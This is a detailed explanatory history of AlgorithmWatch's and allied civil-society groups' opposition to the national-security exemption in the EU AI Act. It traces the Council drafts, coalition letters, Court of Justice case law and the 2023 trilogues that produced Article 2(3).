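# AlgorithmWatch's opposition to the national-security exemption in the EU AI Act

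## AlgorithmWatch, the AI Act and the first drafts of the exemption, 2021 to 2022

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it on 21 April 2021, and the EU adopted it in 2024. It binds companies and public authorities, but Article 2(3) excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit that studies automated decision-making, opposed the national-security part of this exclusion while the EU institutions were negotiating the text. It objected to a blanket exemption, which removes a whole category of uses from the law in advance without testing whether each case requires it. The coalition it belonged to wanted case-by-case exceptions that a state would have to justify as necessary and proportionate.

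Angela Müller, AlgorithmWatch's Head of Policy & Advocacy in 2022, made the organization's early public case against the exemption. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, and Nikolett Aszódi and Kilian Vieth-Ditlmann of its policy team also spoke for it on the Act.

AlgorithmWatch did much of this work with other organisations. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital-rights organisations, coordinated most of the joint campaign through what it called its AI core group. *The EU AI Act and fundamental rights*, an EDRi update from early 2022, named five members that led the group, including Access Now, Panoptykon Foundation and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL). It listed AlgorithmWatch among the other organisations EDRi worked with closely, alongside groups that represent migrants, defendants and people with disabilities. AlgorithmWatch therefore wrote some of the papers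 that carry its name, helped to draft others, and only signed the rest.

### What the Act regulates and how the EU negotiated it

The Act sorts AI systems by risk. Article 5 bans a short list of practices, some with exceptions. In the 2021 drafts, the list included subliminal manipulation, social scoring and police use of live remote biometric identification in public places, which means identifying people at a distance by bodily features such as their faces. The police could still do this to look for a missing child, prevent a terrorist attack or find suspects in serious crimes, normally with prior permission from a judge or an independent authority.

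High-risk systems are the category below the bans and include many tools for policing, migration control, education and recruitment. Their makers must manage risks, check training data, document the system, keep logs and provide for human oversight. Müller (2022) pointed out in *Sachverständigenstellungnahme*, an expert statement for the German parliament, that the draft let makers assess their own compliance for nearly all of these systems. Makers also had to register the systems in a public EU database. AlgorithmWatch wanted the authorities and companies that deploy high-risk systems to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment beforehand and to register their uses in the database too, because a product description doesn't show where a system is used or on whom.

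Police who use live face recognition to search for a missing child rely on an exception to one ban, and the rest of the Act still applies to them. If a system is outside the Act's scope, none of the bans, high-risk duties or database requirements apply. A few words in Article 2(3) could therefore matter more than pages of exceptions later in the Act.

The European Parliament and the Council, where the governments of the member states negotiate and vote, had to agree on the text. Each first settles its own position. In the Council, officials discuss drafts under the country that holds the six-month presidency, the member states' ambassadors (a committee called Coreper) prepare the decision, and ministers adopt a general approach. Parliament and Council then negotiate with the Commission in trilogues, which Biometric Update's *Germany positioned to dig heels in over EU's AI Act biometrics use*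 describes as informal. The negotiators aim for a provisional agreement, which Parliament and Council then each formally adopt. Ceraulo and Reis (2023), in *CDT Europe's AI Bulletin*, a newsletter of the Center for Democracy & Technology, called the trilogues opaque, with little room for consulting civil society. Groups outside the institutions therefore had good reason to press the Council before it fixed its general approach.

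### From military systems to national security

Article 2(3) of the Commission's proposal excluded only AI systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes" and did not mention national security. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law, limited this exclusion to uses under the exclusive remit of the EU's Common Foreign and Security Policy.

In the autumn of 2021, France reported that the Commission considered national security to be outside the regulation by nature, so its silence on the subject was not meant to bring intelligence services under the Act. France's remark appears in the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a table of comments from seventeen governments. France considered the silence risky, and wrote that several institutions feared the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, would interpret the law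 differently unless the text expressly mentioned the point. It proposed a sentence making the regulation "without prejudice to Article 4(2) of the TEU", the treaty clause that leaves national security the sole responsibility of each member state, and added that it could accept other wording. The Netherlands asked for an explicit exclusion. Slovakia wanted the Council's lawyers to examine whether the EU had the power to regulate such matters, and gave private firms that supply AI to national-security bodies as one example.

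The French and Dutch requests differ more than they seem to. A "without prejudice" sentence leaves the boundary between EU law and national security where the treaties set it, and the Court resolves any dispute about where that is. An exclusion sets the boundary in the Act itself.

Slovenia, which held the presidency in the second half of 2021, chose the exclusion. Its compromise text of 29 November, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), added "or national security" to the Commission's sentence exempting systems developed or used exclusively for military purposes. The presidency called this a clarification but also the main change to the Act's scope, and cited Article 4(2) as its reason.

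The presidency also rewrote the recital, replacing the link to the Common Foreign and Security Policy with an argument that public international law was the more appropriate framework for AI in military activities, including the use of lethal force. It added a safeguard under which a system developed exclusively for military purposes would come back under the Act if anyone used it for something else. This safeguard covered only military systems. Because the article excluded systems "developed *or* used" for national security, on a literal reading a tool built solely for an intelligence service could have stayed outside the Act even after the police used it.

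France took over the presidency in January 2022 and added a provision that EDRi criticised as a further national-security loophole. In urgent situations, for exceptional reasons of public security, the police could put a high-risk system into service and obtain authorisation afterwards. This was a smaller change than the Slovenian one, since it postponed one check and left the system under the Act.

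On 18 November 2022 Coreper examined the Czech presidency's final draft and agreed unanimously to send it to the ministers without changes (Council of the EU, 2022). The ministers adopted it as the general approach on 6 December. According to Pingen (2023), in *Council's Common Position on Artificial Intelligence Act*, the text excluded national security, defence and military purposes, with "defence" now added to the other two. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations* reported that the exemption covered both the marketing and the use of such systems and reflected the will of a number of member states. Because Coreper voted on a package of many articles, a government with doubts about one of them had little reason to block the rest, so the unanimous vote does not show that every government wanted the exemption.

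### AlgorithmWatch's first objections

AlgorithmWatch took up the clause late because the national-security part did not exist at first. *Draft AI Act*, its August 2021 response to the Commission's consultation, called the law's scope "porous" and argued that the Act should cover systems according to their impact, not their type of technology. The recommendations in its summary concern matters such as the database, legal remedies and a ban on biometric mass surveillance, but not the military exclusion.

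Three months later, AlgorithmWatch was one of ten organisations that drafted a joint statement on the Act, which more than a hundred groups signed. The text, reproduced in Statewatch's *EU: Artificial Intelligence Act must put human rights first*, sets out nine goals. The drafters objected to one exemption from scope, for the EU's own large-scale IT systems, but did not mention national security, probably because they published on 30 November 2021, one day after the date on the Slovenian text.

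ECNL then wrote the coalition's first detailed answer, *Artificial Intelligence Act Amendments*. AlgorithmWatch endorsed it, as ECNL noted on 23 March 2022 in *EU AI Act needs clear safeguards for AI systems*. ECNL doubted that anyone could say in advance which technology serves national security exclusively. Its example was Pegasus, phone spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group. Pegasus was nominally a national-security product, but states had allegedly also used and abused it in law enforcement. ECNL warned that governments could bring back a banned system by declaring national security to be its sole purpose. It also found the military exclusion unclear, and asked whether face recognition by soldiers on a peacekeeping mission would count as a military purpose.

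ECNL proposed that states should always have to show strict necessity and proportionality, but the amendment it drafted was weaker. It would still have allowed exemptions for exclusive national-security use, "without prejudice to the application of Union law" to activities already subject to that law, and it did not contain the words "necessity" or "proportionality". ECNL also proposed narrowing the military exclusion to operations by military capabilities under the Common Foreign and Security Policy.

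AlgorithmWatch made the argument in its own name on 26 September 2022, when Müller appeared before the Digital Committee of the German parliament. The German government wanted to regulate AI for security authorities separately from the main text, and the committee asked its experts whether this made sense. Müller saw some merit in it, since separate rules could fit the special responsibilities of public administration. But the negotiations were far advanced, and a company working for an authority might be covered by neither set of rules. Either way, Müller said, neither set should contain a blanket exemption for national security, which would be an "extremely dangerous step", and the German government should clearly oppose one.

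Müller argued that such an exemption would let authorities use unreliable and unsafe systems in highly sensitive areas without additional requirements, and that national security was a legally vague concept that could easily serve as a pretext for systems the Act would otherwise forbid. He also argued that the exemption was unnecessary, because governments would remain free to make their own security policy even if the companies that build AI for it had to meet the Act's basic requirements. He cited a 2020 judgment of the Court of Justice to support the view that EU rules can apply in this field. *Our statement on the draft AI Act to the German government*, AlgorithmWatch's English summary of the hearing, lists the demands for no blanket exemption and a broad definition of AI first.

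That autumn AlgorithmWatch and ten other organisations wrote to Ivan Bartoš, the Czech deputy prime minister for digitisation, and to his colleagues in the other member states. In the letter, which AlgorithmWatch published as *Civil society open letter demands to ensure fundamental rights protections*, national security is the fourth of five shortcomings that the signatories found in the Council's draft. They warned that whenever a state invoked national security, the public sector could use intrusive AI without special limits, which could lead to mass surveillance. This warning comes almost word for word from ECNL's paper. The signatories also made a new proposal, that the Council replace the blanket exemption with one for AI systems "falling outside of the scope of Union law".

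The effect of the new wording would have depended on whether EU market rules can bind the suppliers of security services, which is disputed. If Müller was right that they can, the wording would have kept those suppliers under the Act. A government convinced that national security lies wholly outside EU law could have accepted it without losing anything. The signatories were in effect asking ministers to leave the question to the Court of Justice, which France had wanted to avoid a year earlier, but the ministers kept the exclusion.

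On the day the Council adopted its position, AlgorithmWatch published an article on Germany's part in the negotiations, *How the German government decided not to protect people against the risks of AI* (2022). AlgorithmWatch accused the Council of "lavish exemptions for security agencies". The ban on remote biometric identification now covered only live use by the police and those working for them, with a number of exceptions. AlgorithmWatch added that none of the Act's provisions, including the ban, would apply where member states alluded to their national security.

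This slightly overstates the law. The test in the Slovenian wording was the purpose for which a system was developed or used, and a minister's mention of national security would not have been enough to meet it. But the wording assigned no one to check that purpose, and AlgorithmWatch's concern about how governments would use the national-security label does not depend on whether a mention alone would have been enough.

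AlgorithmWatch, citing sources in government and parliament, said the German interior ministry under Nancy Faeser had demanded weaker limits on remote biometric identification and more exemptions for AI in law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control. Both demands concerned rules within the Act. Ceraulo and Reis list what police and migration authorities gained from the general approach, including a full exemption from registering their systems in the public database. AlgorithmWatch did not attribute the national-security exclusion to the ministry, and the dates would not fit, since the exclusion was already in the draft of 29 November 2021 and Faeser took office that December.

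Even on biometrics, the German position was more complicated than the article's title suggests. heise online's *AI Regulation* listed the German government among those who had called for a general ban on biometric mass surveillance but failed to persuade most member states. A government position paper that the civil-rights group Digitalcourage later published helps reconcile the two accounts. According to *In Brussels, governments and parliament discuss a law on artificial intelligence*, Berlin opposed real-time face recognition by the police but wanted to let investigators search recorded images.

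Germany supported the general approach. In a statement for the minutes (Council of the EU, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2022), it saw "some need for improvements on certain aspects", referred to its written comments of 8 November and hoped that negotiators would take them up in the trilogues. Ten weeks earlier, Müller had asked the government to take a clear stand on national security, which the statement does not mention.

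## The case against a blanket exemption, made during the 2023 negotiations

The European Parliament voted on its version of the AI Act in June 2023, with the trilogues due to start immediately after. In AlgorithmWatch's press release on the vote, *EU Parliament vote on AI Act*, Aszódi welcomed a full ban on live remote biometric identification and new duties for authorities that deploy high-risk systems. The release also listed corrections for the trilogues to make, because Parliament had not banned profiling systems in migration control or let public-interest organisations complain on behalf of people harmed. The release does not mention the national-security exemption. It dealt with Parliament's text and the exemption was the Council's addition, but the list of corrections would have been a natural place to raise it.

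### Five joint texts, July to November

The following month, AlgorithmWatch and twelve other organisations drafted a statement for the opening of the trilogues, and about 150 groups signed it. The signatories called on the institutions to "reject the Council's addition of a blanket exemption" for AI systems developed or used for national-security purposes. This was the sixth of eight demands on state surveillance, and the drafters gave no separate reasons for it.

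In September, EDRi coordinated a statement on police AI, which Statewatch published as *Police AI needs strict limits and controls, warn civil society organisations*. AlgorithmWatch was one of 115 signatories. The annex repeated the July demand and tied it to Article 2(3) of the Council's text. The signatories also wanted police, migration and national-security agencies to have an equal duty to register their high-risk systems in the EU database. This went well beyond deleting an exemption, because intelligence services would have had to disclose their tools in a public register.

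More than sixty organisations signed *The AI Act must protect the Rule of Law* (2023), a letter that the European Civic Forum drafted with ECNL and the Civil Liberties Union for Europe and published on 28 September. AlgorithmWatch did not help draft the letter but signed it, and is listed among the German organisations in the copy on Amnesty International's site. The signatories asked legislators to reject the Council's amendment to Article 2. They proposed instead that each exception from the Act's duties should need its own assessment, in line with the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights and the rulings of the Court of Justice.

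The next letter was more general. On 23 October, a day before another trilogue, twelve organisations including AlgorithmWatch wrote to Parliament's negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoş Tudorache. In the letter, which Amnesty International published as *Parliament must stand strong on AI Act fundamental rights protections* (2023), they said it was essential that the Act regulate AI in law enforcement, migration and national security. They singled out bans, such as those on biometric mass surveillance and predictive policing, and the fundamental rights impact assessment as achievements to defend.

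On 29 November, a week before the trilogue of 6 December, AlgorithmWatch and fourteen other organisations wrote to the governments. In the letter, which Access Now published as *Council of the E.U. risks failing human rights in the AI Act* (2023), they wrote that a blanket exemption would give authorities "an unjustifiably broad loophole" for claiming that AI in law enforcement, border management or national security need not meet important protections. Their demand was milder. They asked that the Act "must avoid arbitrary exemptions", which even a minister who thought the exemption well founded could have agreed with. The signatories had not lowered their aim, however, and in a footnote in the copy from ENAR, the European Network Against Racism (2023), they referred ministers to the July and September statements for their full demands.

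### The coalition's reasons

Most of these texts cover the exemption in a sentence or two. The coalition explained its position at greater length on 3 April 2024 in AlgorithmWatch's *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights*, a joint analysis to which Kilian Vieth-Ditlmann and Nikolett Aszódi contributed for the organisation. The analysis is good evidence of the contributors' reasoning, but they were by then judging the final text, so it doesn't reliably show what negotiators had read in 2023.

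They shared ECNL's earlier worry that a government could bring back a banned system under a security label. They wrote that it could introduce biometric mass surveillance without a fundamental rights impact assessment and without ensuring that the system meets high technical standards or treats groups equally. In 2022, ECNL had described how security tools spread to other uses, with authorities applying technology for detecting terrorism to street activism and compliance with pandemic rules. It doubted that developers would build separate systems for investigating a drug gang and a bomb threat.

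The shared-tool example is weaker than ECNL wanted, because the exemption covers only systems used exclusively for national security. A system that the police also use for drug cases stays under the Act. The argument is stronger when an intelligence service runs its own face-recognition system. That system escapes the bans without being mislabelled, and the public has to rely on the service to use it only for national security. The 2024 analysis raised the concern that countries lacked clear procedures for verifying that a threat was real and serious enough to justify the system.

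The rule-of-law letter argued that national security had no commonly accepted definition and that this invited abuse. It cited the use of Pegasus, the spyware ECNL had already used as its example, against journalists, civil society and opposition politicians in some member states.

The Court of Justice did, however, define national security in its 2020 *La Quadrature du Net* judgment, tying it to the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society. It includes preventing and punishing activities, such as terrorism, that could seriously destabilise a country's constitutional, political, economic or social structures. The Court distinguished such threats from the general risk of disturbances and serious crime, which belongs to public security. Vogiatzoglou, writing on Verfassungsblog in *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), doubts that anyone can apply this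 distinction when a company puts an AI system on the market. The manufacturer has to classify its product in advance, without the hindsight a judge has when classifying a threat. The coalition's complaint therefore still applies, but more narrowly, to the difficulty of using the definition before a system reaches the market.

Pegasus is good evidence that governments invoke national security too broadly, but weaker evidence that the AI Act would have prevented the spying, because the signatories did not explain whether phone spyware counts as an AI system or which of the Act's duties would have stopped its use.

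A further objection was that the exemption removed safeguards where the state has most power over people. The September statement on police AI placed policing, migration and national security among the riskiest uses because they affect the rights to protest, to a fair trial and to seek asylum. An exemption for one of the riskiest uses is hard to explain in a law that adds duties as risk rises. In a letter of 8 August to Florian Tursky, the Austrian state secretary, the Austrian digital-rights group epicenter.works (2023) and ECNL also wrote that without transparency, people cannot seek redress for harm or challenge decisions that may change their lives.

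The 2024 analysis calls the result "a largely digital rights-free zone", which overstates it. As Vogiatzoglou points out, the European Convention on Human Rights does not exclude national security. EU data-protection law also still applies when a security service works with personal data that a private company or the police first collected. The exemption removes the duties that apply before any harm occurs, such as testing a system and assessing its effects on rights. A person who finds out about a harm can still go to court afterwards.

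The exemption also covers private companies. It depends on a system's purpose, not on who builds or runs it, so a firm that develops AI solely for national security is exempt along with its customer. In September the coalition had warned that security technology brings private influence into core functions of government, and had asked that fundamental rights take priority over profit in such systems. Its letters contain little else about suppliers, although this may be its strongest argument, because the duties on developers are ordinary product rules. ECNL had described them in 2022 as very basic requirements that a system be accurate, robust and secure and work as specified. As Müller had argued that year, such rules leave security policy to governments.

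epicenter.works and ECNL also brought in outside voices. The UN Special Rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism had called in March 2023 for the removal of the exclusion, and had warned of "a terrible precedent regionally and globally". A year later the coalition thought this had come true, because the Council of Europe, a separate human-rights organisation, had put broad national-security exemptions into its own convention on AI. The EU's example may have contributed, but many of the same governments sat at both tables and wanted the same thing at each. The two groups also cited a poll in twelve member states, which ECNL had published in November 2022, as proof of serious public concern about AI in national security. This is thin support for their position. People can worry about what security services do with AI and still want their own parliament to make the rules.

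In the rule-of-law letter, the coalition accepted national security as a possible ground for restricting rights, and in the 2024 analysis it accepted national security as a ground for exceptions from the Act. The coalition did not specify in either text who would assess each case, or whether the assessment would take place before a service used the system. The Court of Justice had already given one answer to both questions.

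### Article 4(2) TEU and the Court of Justice

The governments replied that, under Article 4(2) TEU, the EU had no power to legislate on the matter. epicenter.works and ECNL believed that competence was the governments' real concern. The two groups knew of no government that had opposed human-rights safeguards for such AI in principle.

Several governments had already made this argument in court and lost. On 6 October 2020 the Court of Justice of the European Union decided *Privacy International*, a British case, and *La Quadrature du Net*, which joined French and Belgian cases. The disputed laws required telecoms companies to store their customers' traffic and location data, or to pass it to security and intelligence agencies. The governments argued that an EU directive on privacy in electronic communications could not apply to laws that served national security. The court ruled that the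 directive did apply, because the laws required the companies to process data, according to its press release, *Judgments in Case C-623/17, Privacy International* (2020). The judges added in *La Quadrature du Net* that a national-security purpose alone "cannot render EU law inapplicable".

They then said that a state facing a serious threat to national security that is genuine and present or foreseeable may order companies to keep everyone's traffic and location data. The order may last only as long as strictly necessary, and a court or an independent body must be able to review it and issue a binding decision. In the same circumstances, the state may also run automated analysis on all users' data. This is a very clear model of the case-by-case exception the coalition wanted, but it also shows how much surveillance such an exception can allow.

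Douwe Korff, an emeritus professor of international law, applied these rulings to AI in *Opinion on the implications of the exclusion from new binding European instruments* (2022), written for ECNL. He argued that a government acting for national security may not undermine EU rules in fields that EU law covers, such as data protection and the internal market, and he counted the future AI Act among those rules. If a state imposes duties on a body subject to EU law, the duties must respect the Charter, and the Court can check that they do. ECNL concluded from this that there "cannot be a blanket national security exemption" in the Act.

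The conclusion does not follow so easily, because in the telecoms cases national laws limited the effect of an EU directive that already bound the companies. In Article 2(3), the EU limits its own law, so the Act imposes no duties in the exempted area for a government to undermine.

One passage in *La Quadrature du Net* helps the governments. An older data-protection directive had excluded processing for public security, defence and state security. In 2006 the EU's Court of Justice accepted that airlines' transfers of passenger data to a foreign country's authorities fell outside that directive. In 2020 the Court did not overrule that decision. It explained the different outcome by the different wording of the two laws, and noted that the older exclusion applied "regardless of the person carrying out those operations". The exclusion in the adopted AI Act is similarly worded and applies "regardless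 of the type of entity carrying out those activities".

The resemblance is probably deliberate. According to Vogiatzoglou, the member states responded to the 2020 rulings by proposing an almost identical clause in 2021 for a new regulation on electronic privacy. Vogiatzoglou still thinks that the AI Act's version arguably conflicts with the case law, which ranks above the Act. For this argument to succeed, the Court would have to treat its distinction between state action and private involvement as a requirement of the treaties, whereas in the 2020 passage it based the distinction on the wording of one directive. According to *National Security and New Forms of Surveillance*, the reach of EU law over security services that buy spyware and data-mining tools "remains unclear and convoluted".

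The rulings seriously weaken the claim that the EU had no power over companies that supply security services. The telecoms companies acted under orders, whereas an AI supplier chooses to sell its product, so regulating it is closer to ordinary market regulation. But having the power to regulate suppliers does not oblige the EU to use it. Müller told the German parliament in 2022 that EU rules can apply in this field, and the power is enough to support that argument. The 2024 analysis makes the stronger claim that the exemption contradicts established case law, which the 2020 judgments do not settle.

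The governments have the stronger case, even under the existing rulings, when an intelligence service builds and runs its own system. The Court held that the telecoms directive does not apply where a state intercepts communications itself and imposes no duties on companies. National law governs instead, subject to EU data-protection rules for the police.

### Secrecy and the public database

Apart from the question of competence, there is a case for secrecy. A public database entry showing which service uses which system could help people under surveillance avoid it. The September statement on police AI called for national-security agencies to make such entries but did not explain how a secret service could do this and still do its work. Korff went further and wanted outside scientists to have access to test results and the underlying algorithms, with no exception for national security.

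Secrecy still cannot justify an exemption from the whole Act. The final law lets police and migration authorities register less information, in a section of the database that the public cannot see. Legislators could have given intelligence services the same treatment and still applied the bans and product tests, which need not reveal any operation. The Court did something similar in 2020 when it required independent review but left the surveillance itself secret. The coalition opposed all exceptions to public registration, including those for the police, so it never offered the governments this compromise.

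### Military and defence AI

AlgorithmWatch's opposition to the military exclusion was narrower and came mostly through a paper that others wrote. The July and September demands concern only national security. If the negotiators had accepted them in full, the Act would still have excluded military systems, as the Commission originally proposed.

The best evidence that AlgorithmWatch objected to the military part of the exclusion is that in March 2022 it endorsed ECNL's amendments, which would have narrowed the exclusion to certain operations under the EU's common foreign policy. Still, ECNL kept the Council's premise that international law is the more appropriate framework for military AI. It added humanitarian and human-rights law to the recital and cited NATO's principles for the responsible use of AI. It also asked whether the exclusion would cover a system that a company develops on its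 own initiative and then markets to armed forces.

Others rejected the exclusion altogether. Korff found no justification for it and wanted military and dual-use (military and civilian) systems to meet the same conditions as high-risk systems, with a ban on any that nobody could explain or challenge. Francesca Fanucci of ECNL and Catherine Connolly of Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons, also argued against the exclusion in ECNL's *Potential loopholes in new European legislation* in August 2023. According to EDRi's summary of the article, they opposed blanket exemptions for military, defence and national-security systems, and called for risk and impact assessments before deployment and throughout use. AlgorithmWatch wrote neither text, and in the April 2024 analysis it and its partners again discussed only national security.

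## Why the exemption survived: the final negotiations, 2023 to 2024

During the 2023 negotiations, the Council presidency sent the member states' ambassadors papers with restricted circulation, several of which are now public. These show that Parliament resisted the Council's exemption, that the presidency spent the autumn looking for a softer version, and that Parliament had put little in writing on the subject.

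### Parliament's text on scope

Parliament adopted its amendments on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to Parliament's summary. They changed much of Article 2. Parliament wanted the Act to cover people harmed by AI systems, for instance, and to stop companies in the EU from selling banned systems abroad. But it kept the Commission's original military-only exclusion in Article 2(3). Negotiators compared the institutions' versions row by row in a table, and in the Council of the EU copy of 24 November 2023, Parliament's column is blank beside that paragraph. The table marks lines Parliament wanted to remove as "deleted", so the blank means that it proposed no change.

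This was a reasonable way to oppose the exemption, but it left Parliament's negotiators without wording of their own when the governments insisted on some mention of national security. ECNL had drafted an alternative in March 2022, but Parliament did not adopt it.

### The presidency's softer drafts

Spain held the Council presidency in the second half of 2023 and negotiated for the governments. In a Council of the EU note of 25 September, it asked the ambassadors whether they could move towards Parliament's position on the exemption. It suggested a "minor alignment" with the Data Act, a recent EU law on access to data. The new draft still excluded military, defence and national-security activities. The main difference concerned contractors. The exemption in the general approach had covered any entity carrying out such activities, whereas the new version covered only those that a member state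 had entrusted with the task. Negotiators discussed the scope of the Act at the trilogue of 2 and 3 October but did not agree.

Two weeks later the presidency circulated two much weaker options in another Council of the EU note. Under the first, the Act would be "without prejudice to" the states' competences and responsibility for defence and national security, "in line with EU law". The second kept the exclusion for defence but used more flexible wording for national security, and could have added a reference to the relevant case law in the recitals. Either would have let the Court of Justice decide how far the Act bound companies that supply intelligence services. The first option resembled the sentence France had proposed in 2021, before the Council chose an outright exclusion.

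These were officials' suggestions for discussion, and the governments had not approved them. The presidency presented them as part of a package that also covered the bans and the exceptions for the police. The trilogue of 24 October ended without agreement on any of it.

By 24 November the presidency had concluded that Parliament "appears to have no flexibility to accept the wording" of the general approach. It agreed with the governments that the Act had to spell out the exception, but proposed splitting the paragraph in two. One part would protect the states' competences in "public security or national security", and the other would exclude only military and defence uses outright. Mentioning public security favoured the governments, because protecting it is ordinary police work. The ambassadors gave the presidency a revised mandate at meetings on 29 November and 1 December.

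### France and its supporters

The presidency's notes rarely name individual governments. The best evidence on which ones insisted on the exemption comes from *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025). The three reporters worked for the investigative journalism group Investigate Europe and drew on more than 100 documents from Coreper meetings and on several participants in the negotiations. The participants they quote on the final talks are anonymous.

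According to minutes the reporters obtained, France's representative told the other ambassadors on 18 November 2022 that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". At a later meeting, which the reporters do not date, Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria supported the French position. A source in Parliament said of the exemption, "This battle was one of the toughest and we lost it." The French government did not answer the reporters' questions before publication.

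On 18 November 2022 Coreper was examining the Czech presidency's final draft, which already contained the exclusion. France was defending a text that every government then accepted, so although the quotation shows how strongly France felt, it isn't evidence that France changed anything that day. The reporters describe the remark as a demand that all authorities be free to conduct surveillance in public spaces when national security required it, but the sentence they quote does not mention the police or surveillance.

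The list of supporters may matter more than the quotation, because France and the eight others could have blocked the law in the Council. Blocking a law takes at least four states with more than 35% of the EU's population, and these nine had about 43%. The reporters quote no threat to block the law, but a presidency that wanted a deal had to take the possibility seriously.

### The trilogue of 6 to 8 December

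When the last trilogue began, the Act was in some danger because of a separate dispute over foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. In November, France and Germany had tried to remove the planned rules for these models, and Parliament's representatives reportedly ended a meeting early in response. Kai Zenner, an adviser to a German member of Parliament, said in IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure* that the chance of an agreement had then looked like 10% at most.

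According to Agence Europe, negotiators met at 3pm on Wednesday 6 December, settled foundation models first and stopped at 1pm on Thursday. An official who was present told Maggiore and colleagues that they did not start on the bans until 6am, when everyone was exhausted. *22 hours not enough* (Baccini, 2023) reported that the bans on police uses were still unresolved when the talks broke off. Negotiators resumed at 9am on Friday, spent the day on prohibited practices and national security, and reached a deal shortly before midnight.

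The all-night session is a poor explanation for why this argument was lost. The negotiators had a 20-hour break before the Friday session and then almost 15 hours to negotiate the bans and national security. Agence Europe judged that Parliament's approach had prevailed on foundation models and that the Council had the upper hand on Friday.

Parliament's side was also divided. Henning wrote in *The Member States' Wish List*, citing the news site Euractiv, that Tudorache and Iratxe García Pérez supported the Council's demands at least for a time. García Pérez led the Social Democrats in Parliament, and her party governed Spain. Benifei opposed the demands. Because the demands covered a package of bans and police powers, these positions do not show where any of the three stood on Article 2(3).

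### Three wordings of Article 2(3)

Henning's article includes the text that the Council presented during the trilogue, which keeps the two-part structure of November but drops the mention of public security. eucrim's *Spotlight AI Act* summarises the deal as announced on 9 December, which separates national security from military and defence uses in the same way. The Council of the EU note that the presidency sent to the ambassadors on 26 January 2024 contains a different text.

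| | Council's proposal during the trilogue (Henning) | Deal as announced on 9 December 2023 (eucrim) | Text of 26 January 2024 (Council of the EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| States' competence in national security | The Act is "without prejudice to" it | The Act should not affect it | The Act "shall not affect" it |
| Uses excluded outright | Exclusively military or defence | Exclusively military or defence | Exclusively military, defence or national security |

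The adopted Act keeps the January version in substance, which exempts a company that builds AI solely for an intelligence service. Under the December wordings, the Act would have bound the company unless this affected the state's competence, and the Court could have decided that question in light of its 2020 rulings.

The Belgian presidency, which had taken over that month, described the change as small. It wrote that national security "is excluded" and that it had "fine tuned" the wording to match the Data Act and the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for connected products. That description is fair relative to the general approach, which had excluded all three uses, but the change restored what the Council had seemed to give up in the deal as announced.

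It is unclear when national security was added to the exclusion. The presidency wrote that negotiators had agreed the articles in December and that the work in January only brought the recitals into line with them. If so, national security was already in the exclusion on 8 December, and the announcement the next day was incomplete. But officials may instead have added it while drafting. Luca Bertuzzi, who covered the talks for Euractiv, said in *Europe Advances Its AI Act* (Hendrix, 2023) that some articles did not yet have an agreed text. He already spoke of a broad exemption for national security, but he could have meant a clause protecting state competence.

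Two details may explain the change. First, the presidency kept the recital on national security exactly as it stood in the general approach, and a recital explaining an exclusion would have looked odd beside an article without one. Second, the Cyber Resilience Act exempts products made exclusively for national security or defence. Officials could have copied its structure, although the Spanish presidency had not cited it as a model in November. The public papers do not show who asked for the change or whether Parliament received anything for it.

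The final exemption is in one respect narrower than the one the governments had agreed in their general approach. That version dropped the word "exclusively", so it would have exempted the national-security use of a tool even if the police used the same tool for ordinary crime. ECNL's example of a shared system was a much stronger objection to that text than to the final one. The Council's trilogue proposal restored "exclusively", which now limits the exclusion for all three purposes.

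### Weighing the explanations

The best-documented explanation is that the governments wanted the exemption and were unusually united. They had adopted it unanimously in 2022, and the Spanish presidency acknowledged its importance to them while trying to soften it. Unanimity alone does not explain the outcome, because the Council gave up other parts of the same general approach. Nor does French determination, because France also pressed hard on foundation models, with German and Italian support, and largely lost. France had at least eight supporters on national security, and Maggiore and colleagues name no government that took Parliament's side.

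It is well documented that governments gave treaty competence as their reason from the Slovenian draft of 2021 onwards. Treaty competence explains why they wanted the Act to mention national security, but not why they needed an outright exclusion, because the "without prejudice" option of October 2023 would have respected Article 4(2) TEU equally well.

The options differed in how much they left to the Court, which suggests that governments wanted to escape its rulings. France had already written in 2021 of fears that the Court would misread the Act's silence. The Council's 2021 clause for the ePrivacy Regulation, which Vogiatzoglou identified on Verfassungsblog as a precedent, also suggests this motive. Governments drafted that clause for the successor to the directive at issue in the 2020 cases, before the Commission proposed the AI Act, so they can hardly have had AI in mind. The regulation's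 fate was still uncertain when Vogiatzoglou wrote in December 2024, so governments obtained their clause first in the AI Act.

Bertuzzi gave a similar account in December 2023, saying that countries like France did not want "their hands tied" and that national courts could apply an exemption in the Act itself, whereas enforcing the treaties requires the Court of Justice. This overstates the effect, because national courts can refer questions about the Act to the Court, whose interpretation of Article 2(3) is final. The governments gained a more favourable text for the Court to interpret. Their motive remains an inference, though the sequence of drafts and France's own comments make it a strong one.

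It is harder to explain why Parliament gave way. It may have accepted the national-security exclusion in exchange for the bans it won on untargeted scraping of facial images and on emotion recognition at work and in schools. The October package combined the Act's scope with the bans, and negotiators dealt with both on the same Friday, but no published paper records such an exchange. The presidency's January note lists what the Council conceded on other points. The Council accepted supervision by data-protection authorities or similarly independent bodies to keep the exceptions for the police, and control by the Commission to keep an emergency procedure for untested systems. The note lists no concession made in return for the national-security exclusion. Parliament may have accepted the exclusion as part of the whole deal, or may have thought in December that it had agreed to something narrower.

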